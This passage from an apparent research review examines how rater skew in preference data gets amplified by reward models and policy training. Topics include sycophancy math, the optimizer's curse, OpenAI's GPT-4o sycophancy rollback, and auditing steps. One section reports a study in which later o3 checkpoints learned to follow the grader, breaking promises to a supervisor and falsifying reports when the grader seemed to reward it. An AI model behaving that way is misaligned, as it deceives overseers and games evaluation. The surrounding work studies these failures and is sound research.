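More recent work partly supports that reading. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people can use a hedge well if it reliably marks an error. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the messages from an AI partner that were wrong, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant change for correct ones. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged messages were correct, and the hedges had no significant effect.

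A rater who penalises every hedge would train the model to stop giving that signal. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people got more of their own answers right when the model hedged in the first person, but trusted its answer less. If raters choose the response they trust more, they will reject the one that helps people more. The harm may extend beyond English speakers, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports excessive reliance in other languages too.

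### When checking costs effort

Raters sometimes review an AI's suggested label instead of comparing two responses. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) studied this with 2,784 crowdworkers, using expert labels as the correct answers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. Half also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

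The extra typing made people accept more figures. They let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy hardly changed, at 68 percent with the typing and 66 percent without. Even that difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved while sensitivity stayed about the same. A manager who tracked only accuracy would have seen no problem, or even a slight improvement, while more of the AI's mistakes entered the data.

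A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of participants had no meaningful effect on these results. The bonus averaged only about 7.5 pence per participant, which is too little to rule out incentives, but the pattern of mistakes also suggests that people had trouble noticing errors. They caught 82 percent of misspelled figures and only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, although they also rejected more correct figures.

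### Inconsistent raters who lean the same way

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that inconsistent ratings are just noise, which is how developers commonly treat them. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, apparently at random. But in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

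PluriHarms has no gold labels, so the more permissive raters may have been right. Some of the link between strictness and consistency could also be arithmetic. A rater who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more reliable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Still, their result means that a developer who filters for consistency may be choosing a stricter or more lenient standard of harm without intending to.

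Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained little of the inconsistency, so screening applicants by those traits would not work. A developer would have to detect the inconsistency by repeating questions.

### Two untested explanations

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's rater-state hypothesis proposes that strain changes what raters reward. They present no data, but they say what evidence would count for and against it. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for unconditional validation should grow with the amount of distressing material they have read. The preference should appear mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss, whereas raters who simply like warmth would favor warm answers about equally on every subject. Stable choices over time, after allowing for changes in topics and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Testing the link to exposure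 requires records of what each rater read and when, which outsiders don't have.

The other conjecture is that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own prompts, a question that Lambert's book credits to John Schulman. Of all raters, prompt writers most resemble equity analysts. They have private information, because they know what they meant and a stranger has to guess. They may also have a stake in the answer, because a prompt often contains an opinion they want confirmed. Having a stranger judge the answers might therefore remove a skew but also lose information.

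The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since those voters wrote the prompts. But they also differed from the annotators in the other datasets in the models they saw, the subjects they discussed and the instructions they followed. Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment covers only the other half of the comparison, because the crowdworkers were all judging responses to a belief that wasn't their own.

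### Measuring accuracy and skew in the same raters

None of these studies measures both how much accuracy raters add over a cheaper signal and how far the same raters' errors skew in one direction. Beck and colleagues come closest. They measured accuracy and errors in both directions for each participant, but the participants were checking figures in tables, and the study had no automated judge to compare them with. A developer with its own rater records could have made the comparison without publishing it.

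An experiment to fill the gap could go as follows.

1. Recruit people to write prompts that state their view on a checkable question, and have experts establish the answers without a time limit.
2. For each prompt, prepare a correct and an incorrect response of similar length and tone. The correct one should agree with the writer for half of the prompts and contradict the writer for the rest. Add some pairs of equally accurate responses that differ only in how warmly they treat the writer's view.
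3. Have the writer and a stranger judge each pair separately, and have an AI judge do the same as the benchmark.
4. Randomly assign people to a flat fee, a substantial bonus for matching the gold label, or a bonus for agreeing with other raters. Independently of pay, give half of them three minutes and the rest as long as they like, with access to search.

Suppose the AI judge is right on 75 percent of pairs, whether or not the truth agrees with the writer, while human raters are right on 88 percent when the truth agrees with the writer and 73 percent when it doesn't. The human raters would then show the same pattern as the surveyor, because they are more accurate than the AI judge overall, at about 81 percent, but less accurate when the writer is wrong.

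Random assignment would help explain the lean. If the gold-label bonus reduced it, incentives would be at least partly responsible, and if time and search reduced it, perception would be too. Comparing the judgments of writers and strangers on the same pairs would test the own-prompt conjecture, and comparing their accuracy would show how much the writers' private knowledge helps.

The equal-accuracy pairs would need the most data. Distinguishing a 53 percent preference for the warmer response from an even split takes about 2,200 independent judgments, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a 3-point difference between two pay schemes takes about 4,400 judgments under each scheme. If each rater judged 20 pairs, and judgments by the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, these numbers would nearly triple, to about 6,300 and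 12,600.

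## What training does with a skew in the feedback

Suppose again that raters choose the warmer of two equally good responses 53 percent of the time. A reward model can learn this 3-point lean without anyone noticing, because training fits whatever pattern the choices contain. Policy training can then make the lean much larger.

### From 53 percent to 77 percent

Run backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap between two scores that best fits an observed share of choices, P:

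r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log odds of choosing A. A share of 50 percent gives a gap of 0, and 53 percent gives a gap of 0.12. Given enough comparisons, random errors in the choices largely cancel, and the reward model learns a gap close to 0.12.

For policy training, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard formula for the policy that best balances high reward against the penalty for drifting from the original model. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

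Suppose the original model gives warm and cool responses equally often, and β is 10. The extra 0.12 of reward multiplies the odds of a warm response by e^1.2, or about 3.3, so the trained policy gives a warm response 77 percent of the time.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Warm share, starting from 50% | Warm share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 11% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 10 | 77% | 27% |
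| 20 | 92% | 55% |

If β is 1 and the policy starts evenly split, it reproduces the raters' 53 percent. Higher values exaggerate the skew, because training optimizes for high scores rather than for matching the raters' proportions. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect of a known rater skew in a commercial pipeline. A real policy may also stop well short of the ideal solution.

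### Training amplifies accuracy too

The same arithmetic applies to whatever the raters know. Suppose that on hard factual questions they choose the correct response 52 percent of the time when both responses are equally warm. Correctness then adds 0.08 to the reward and warmth adds 0.12. If each question has one correct and one incorrect response, and the warmer one is correct half the time, training with β at 10 has these effects:

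| | Raters | Policy before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the warm response when it is correct | 55% | 50% | 88% |
| Picks the warm response when it is wrong | 51% | 50% | 60% |
| Picks the correct response overall | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Picks the warm response overall | 53% | 50% | 74% |

The trained policy is more accurate than both the original model and the raters, but it is also far more skewed. When the warm response is wrong, the policy gives it more often than it did before training. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see a 14-point improvement and miss the skew.

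A small lean does the most damage on questions where raters can barely tell which response is right. If raters chose the correct response 70 percent of the time on an easier question, correctness would add 0.85 to the reward, and the same policy would almost never give the warm, wrong response.

### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this kind of amplification happens for sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, and let r be its reward. For the ideal policy,

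change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^βr) / mean of e^βr,

where the covariance and the mean are both taken over the original model's responses. Agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average weight, e^βr, than correcting ones, and falls if they have a lower one.

For two types of response, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between their average weights, where p is the original share of agreeing responses. In the 77 percent example, the weights are 3.32 and 1, with a mean of 2.16, so the share of agreeing responses rises by 0.25 × 2.32 / 2.16, or 27 percentage points. If the original model agreed with the user only 1 percent of the time, the same weights would raise that to about 3 percent. A model that already corrects users reliably is therefore much harder to make sycophantic, at least with moderate pressure.

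When β is small, e^βr is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this reward gap, since comparing two agreeing responses doesn't show whether agreement is better. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' preferences correctly, the gap in average reward equals the log odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over these mixed pairs. If raters chose the agreeing response 53 percent of the time in every mixed pair, the average log odds would be 0.12.

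### Why a majority is not enough

Raters can choose agreeing responses most of the time without giving them a higher average reward, because log odds give extra weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60 percent of the time. The tenth is so obviously bad, perhaps because it endorses a dangerous dose of medicine, that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing responses win 54 percent of mixed pairs overall, but their average log odds are

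0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09.

Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. But this effect disappears once β exceeds about 0.1, because the policy can drop the terrible responses and keep the ones that raters like. At β = 10, a policy that started at 50 percent agreement would end at 98 percent. A negative average tilt should not reassure a developer much if most agreeing responses still score higher than most corrections.

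A few excellent corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99 percent of corrections score 0 and the other 1 percent score 3. Starting from an even split, the agreement rate rises to 70 percent with β at 1, then falls to 60 percent with β at 2 and 20 percent with β at 3, as the rare excellent corrections make up more of the responses. More pressure doesn't always increase sycophancy, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from a lightly trained model to a heavily trained one.

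The Bradley–Terry model can also misrepresent raters' preferences. It assigns each response one score, so it can't represent circular preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses, where raters usually prefer the second to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and the third to the second. The average log-odds tilt favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

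They also prove a limit on how much a poor fit can reduce the reward gap. If all actual and fitted choice probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10 and 90 percent, an average fitting error of 1 percentage point can reduce the gap by at most 0.11. That is almost as large as a 0.12 tilt, so the theorem guarantees little about small leans unless the reward model fits very well.

These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and real training meets none of these conditions.

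### Testing the prediction

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the policy. In best-of-N selection, the original model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for this case:

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Raising U to a high power makes all but the top-scoring responses count for almost nothing. With N at 100, the winner comes on average from around the 99th percentile, so the result depends on whether agreeing responses are common near the very top.

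The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

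Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest was more than 15 times the size of the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher average reward on the remaining prompts, which fits the mixed evidence that raters usually, but not reliably, prefer the truth.

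The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some match with the theory was likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. But the test does show that a tilt measured on one model's responses can predict whether selection will make another model's responses more or less sycophantic.

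They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the trained version was more sycophantic across all prompts combined. This is harder to interpret, since most prompts tilted toward correction. The result is consistent with the theory if the tilts toward agreement were larger, or if the original model had more room to change on the prompts that tilted that way.

The experiment doesn't establish how much of the skew toward agreement came from raters. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced more encouraging or assertive prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no correct answer. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so agreeing was not clearly a mistake. The 30 to 40 percent figure is best read as how often these reward models favour agreeing responses written in this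 way.

### How selection turns noise into bias

Selection can also produce a bias when the original judgments have none. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

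If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest averages 1.54 with 10 such options and 2.51 with 100. The effect weakens when one option really is better, because luck then has less influence on which estimate is highest. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart, up from 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper, so the effect weakens more slowly than they first reported.

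This happens to forecasters too. *From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) studied people who chose a new product to launch, forecast its demand and decided how much to make. Their forecasts were unbiased across all products but too high for the products they chose. Under some conditions, picking a product at random would have earned more, presumably because people who picked the most promising product also made too much of it. More complicated information made people's forecasts noisier and people therefore more overconfident, even when it was statistically equivalent to simpler information.

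Choosing the option that looks best is still usually a good idea. *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a Tuck School of Business article on related experiments, explains that the mistake is to keep believing the inflated estimate afterwards. Feiler and Tong found that a second, independent forecast of the chosen product greatly reduced the problem, even when both forecasters had the same information. The second forecast wasn't used to choose the product, so the selection didn't bias it upward.

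Best-of-N selection creates the same problem for a reward model. If many responses are equally good, the winner's score will be too high, and the excess will grow with N. A second reward model with independent errors would score the winner more accurately. More comparisons would also help by reducing the errors that inflate the score. Neither remedy corrects a skew that raters share, because a reward model trained on their choices would learn it too.

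An inflated score doesn't by itself make the policy warmer or more agreeable. If errors are equally large for all kinds of response, each kind benefits equally from lucky errors. But errors may be larger for one kind, for instance because the reward model has seen few examples of it. Suppose warm and cool responses are equally good and equally common, with an average reward of 0, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 for warm responses and 1 for cool ones. By the covariance formula, warm responses make up 65 percent of the output when β is 1 and 92 percent when β is 2.

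No rater in this example prefers warmth, and the average reward doesn't favour it either. Warm responses win because more of them have very high scores by accident. Someone who looked only at the finished policy could easily blame the raters for a preference they don't have. Collecting more comparisons of the poorly covered kind can distinguish the two causes, because it should shrink a skew caused by noise but not one caused by a shared taste.

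### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o. At the time, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour more agreeable responses. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

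A modest change in weighting could reverse the model's behaviour. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.10 lower than a plain one on the primary signal but 0.30 higher in user ratings.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Net reward for flattery | Flattering share with β at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.06 | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | +0.02 | 55% |

The model started from an even split, so training on the first mix reduces flattery and training on the second increases it, even though the ratings lean the same way in both cases.

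OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which could easily be skewed in the same direction as the ratings in the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, a more flattering model will also tend to do well when similar users judge it. The testers' unease was useful because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles and not just reporting whether they liked it.

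The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

This is the clearest public case of a skew in feedback reaching a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no comparison with a version that left out the user ratings. The ratings came from people judging answers to their own prompts, so the episode is better evidence about users than about hired raters.

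### Models that learn what the grader wants

Besides making a favoured kind of response more common, training might teach a capable model to work out what its grader rewards and adapt to it. A grader here is any process that scores a model's responses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Their grader is automated, so the results bear on human raters only indirectly.

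A model that follows its grader normally behaves the same as one that follows its developers, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers used invented articles and memos to train one copy of the model to believe, falsely, that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If the model's code changed to match the style that the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader.

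The researchers needed the conflict because simpler versions of the test had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Choices changed much less between versions when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

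The researchers then used a preference that matters more than coding style. They gave the model a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using the tool was the way to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
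| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the more dishonest when it believed the grader didn't. Someone who tested it only when it believed honesty was rewarded would have concluded that training had improved its honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

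The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. Some support comes from models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, that training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

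If the same thing happens with a reward model trained on human choices, a skew could spread beyond the prompts where raters showed it. A policy that has merely become warmer will give warm answers where training encouraged them, but one that infers what raters like could flatter users on subjects no rater judged. Retraining might not remove the tendency. Højmark and colleagues suggest that correcting such a model may only teach it what the grader wants in the corrected situations, while it keeps following the grader everywhere else.

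## Testing preference data for a skew

Retraining may not undo what a model has learned about its grader, so it makes sense to check the raters' choices for a skew before training. A developer who suspects that raters overrate long answers can do this in six steps. The second step, getting correct answers from outside the data, is usually the most expensive, but without it the developer learns much less from the others.

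### Step 1: Name the direction and the standard

Before looking at the data, the developer writes down which feature raters seem to favour, on what kind of prompt, and why favouring it would be a mistake. A testable claim would be that raters choose the longer answer even when it adds nothing correct or useful. Saying only that raters like long answers isn't enough, because people may need the detail. It also helps to decide in advance how big an effect would matter, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do in their plan for testing whether strain changes what raters reward. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to count any small difference as support.

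The standard can be a policy as well as a fact. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. The strongest feature in Chatbot Arena votes was refusal, and responses that refused the user's request had a win rate 31 percentage points lower, with length held constant. Where this feature was strongest, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning response was often unsafe. Raters in HH-RLHF leaned the other way, and responses that went along with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse. The Arena voters knew what they wanted, so their votes are errors only by the standard of a safety policy, which the developer has to supply.

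A common mistake at this step is to assume that a feature's name explains why raters dislike it. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that these responses brought up sustainability when users hadn't asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting or buying second-hand. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. The raters were right to mark these responses down, but a reward model trained on their ratings could end up penalising sustainability itself, even in answers to people who asked about it.

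### Step 2: Get gold labels and count errors in each direction

Next, the developer draws a random sample of pairs and determines which response in each pair is better, using a more reliable method than ordinary rating, such as a fact check with no time limit. The sample is random because checking only the pairs that raters disagreed on would miss every pair where they agreed on the wrong answer.

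*Play Favorites* (2025), a paper on bias in AI judges, compares its ordinary annotators' labels with those of a separate team that had more expertise and training. On 210 randomly chosen responses, the ordinary annotators' accuracy against the team's labels averaged 91 percent, but the errors in the remaining 9 percent could still be skewed in one direction.

Suppose a developer gets gold labels for 400 pairs, and the longer response is better in exactly half of them. The raters choose as follows:

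| | Chose the longer response | Chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 175 | 25 |
| Shorter response is better | 55 | 145 |

The raters are right on 320 pairs, or 80 percent. In their 80 errors, they chose the longer response 55 times and the shorter 25 times, so the signed error is (55 − 25) / 400, or +7.5 percentage points. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a gap of 30 would be about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so chance is a poor explanation.

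Evaluators with the same accuracy can have very different signed errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared human annotators with a panel of three AI judges on 100 pairs, each with one response from a larger model and one from a smaller model. The humans and the panel agreed on only 74 percent of pairs, but the larger model's win rate was 63 percent with the humans and 66 percent with the panel, so their disagreements nearly cancelled out. If the panel had favoured the same model in every disagreement, the agreement rate would still have been 74 percent.

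Gold labels are often least reliable on the cases that matter most. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a study of AI judges that prefer their own writing, used a panel of other AI judges as its gold standard. People agreed with the panel on 80.2 percent of all items but on only 43.8 percent of the items the study classed as biased. A developer who checked only the overall figure would trust the resulting estimate of bias too much.

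Using too few gold labellers causes a different problem. Any error in the gold label affects every rater's score in the same way, so it looks like an error the raters share. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied 32 AI judges on language tasks where 100 people had labelled each item. With all 100 labels as the reference, the judges' errors on one task were as varied as those of about 6.5 independent people. With only five labels per item, the errors in the same answers seemed only as varied as those of about 4.4 people.

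### Step 3: Regress the choices on quality and the suspect feature

Forecasters test a forecast by regressing the outcome on it. If the forecast is unbiased, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, and nothing else known at the time improves the prediction. The 400 gold-labelled pairs allow a similar test. Raters' choices matched the gold label 76 percent of the time when they chose the longer response (175 of 230) and 85 percent of the time when they chose the shorter one (145 of 170). A choice of the longer response is therefore a less reliable predictor of the gold label, which means that raters gave length too much weight.

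If every response has a quality score, the developer can instead use the extended Bradley–Terry formula to predict the choices from the differences in quality and length between the two responses. An intercept measures any preference for the response shown first.

The weak point is the quality score. Suppose raters respond only to quality, quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, and half the variance in the quality score is measurement error. A linear regression on standardized variables then gives length almost a quarter as much weight as the quality score. Longer answers are better on average in this example, so the length term picks up some of the quality that the score missed. Collecting more data won't fix this, but measuring quality more accurately will.

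Which model wrote each response can also distort the length term. If one model writes better and longer answers than the rest, the regression will attribute some of their quality to length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models pick up such differences between models. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 subsets and missing from 5, and compared the predictions for each pair when it was and wasn't in the training data. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 models, which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of how well the reward models did. A developer can add a term for each model to the regression or, more simply, compare only responses by the same model.

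Most datasets have no quality score, so researchers often measure how choices relate to one feature at a time. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI annotator to decide which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as confidence or verbosity, and compared its answer with the human choice. Its measure, strength, is the share of all pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the response with less.

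On 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confidence. These figures don't show that voters care more about length than about truth, because an AI annotator can tell which response is wordier much more easily than which is correct, and many pairs may not differ in correctness at all. The traits also overlap. Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged" when it correlates with people's choices, and they warn that the correlation doesn't establish cause or intent.

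### Step 4: Compare responses that differ only in the feature

A developer can also try to hold quality constant, rather than adjust for it, by rewriting a response to have more of one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The paper compared these two rewrites because comparing the first with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar.

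People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair and the majority deciding. These are the shares that preferred the version with more of the feature:

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

People liked structured answers about as much as the models did, so the 89.5 percent is not a fault in the models. The models differed from people on length and jargon, which people mostly disliked.

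The jargon result shows why controlled pairs are useful. In a sample of the data used to train those reward models, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Someone who audited only that data would conclude that raters slightly prefer jargon. In the controlled pairs, where the response with jargon showed no more expertise than the other, people rejected it about four times out of five. The gap is large, but part of it could have other causes because the people and prompts also differed.

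Rewriting an answer to change one feature usually changes others too. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A rater might prefer the long answer for its extra facts or reject it for its technical language. Where the appendix should give the instruction for removing structure, it gives the one for removing agreement with the user. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the answers in their structure pairs also differed in how much they agreed with the user. A developer should have someone read a sample of the pairs and reject those that differ in substance.

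### How many judgments the test needs

A hundred pairs are enough to detect a preference rate as far from 50 percent as 33.7 or 89.5 percent, but far too few to detect a small preference. If raters' true preference rate for the longer response were 53 percent, a test with 100 pairs would detect the skew only about 9 percent of the time.

The earlier estimate of about 2,200 judgments comes from a standard formula. Let 1.96 be the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 the value that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Then

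n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / (0.53 − 0.50)² ≈ 2,180 independent pairs.

The squared lean is in the denominator, so detecting a lean half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

Now suppose the developer collects 2,400 pairs of matched quality, and the longer answer wins 55 percent of them. If raters had no preference, the standard error of the share would be √(0.25 / 2,400), or 1.02 percentage points, which gives

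z = (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.0102 = 4.9.

Chance would almost never produce such a result. The lean in log odds is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.12 to 0.28. A reward model trained on such choices would give the longer answer the same advantage in score. At an optimisation pressure of 10, this advantage would move a policy from an even split to 88 percent long answers.

The test assumes that the two answers in each pair are equally good. If the longer answers are slightly better, 55 percent may be a reasonable result, and a larger sample would only measure the effect of that difference in quality more precisely.

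### Why repeated judgments count for less

The formula also assumes 2,400 independent judgments. In practice each rater judges many pairs, and a rater who likes long answers tends to like them every time. If each rater judges m pairs, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.1, the same 2,400 judgments can give quite different results:

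| Raters | Pairs each | Effective sample | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 | 4.9 |
| 240 | 10 | 1,263 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 490 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 100 | 220 | 1.5 |

With 24 raters, the result is no longer significant. Giving them more pairs hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which is 240 here. To reach 2,180, the developer needs at least 218 raters.

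This correction applies when the developer wants to draw conclusions about a wider pool of raters. If the same 24 people supplied all the training data, only their lean matters, and the original z of 4.9 is close to right. The developer could therefore be sure that this dataset leans toward length but unsure whether a dataset from new raters would.

Several raters may also judge the same pair, and their errors may be related. The clearest measurements come from panels of AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In one example with 100 pairs, the 1,000 votes gave a z of 2.03 when the researchers treated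 every vote as independent, but only 1.52 when they treated each pair as one observation. On one type of question, 28 percent of the samples they drew were significant only when every vote was treated as independent, compared with at most 2 percent on mathematics.

More accurate judges were even less independent. Three leading models from different companies were right on about 92 percent of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the result is a reason not to substitute agreement among accurate judges for gold labels.

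Shared errors may or may not lean in one direction. They did in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of items. On those items, 51 percent of the mistakes were the answer "contradiction", which was right for 16.5 percent of items overall. Li and colleagues split the combined error of their 32 judges into a part that was constant across items and a part that varied. The constant part was 11.3 percent of the squared error on one task and 0.1 percent on another. Correlated errors are a reason to look for a skew, but the developer still has to count errors in each direction to find one.

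### Step 5: Search for features nobody suspected

The first four steps can only find a lean that someone thought to test. Movva and colleagues search for the rest as follows:

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. It has 32 features in all, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
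3. For each feature, they show a language model five pairs with high values and ask what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its actual values.
4. They use logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature relates to people's choices, with length held constant.

These features predicted choices about two-thirds as well as a trained reward model, measured by improvement over guessing. The share was 93 percent for Chatbot Arena but only 30 percent for HH-RLHF, so in HH-RLHF a reward model can learn much that this search would miss. As a check, the researchers compared the features with written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. About 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with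 33 percent for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices. Each method produced 50 features across five datasets, and 43 of the autoencoder's significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the older method's. Inverse Constitutional AI also did not detect the Arena voters' preference for unsafe responses.

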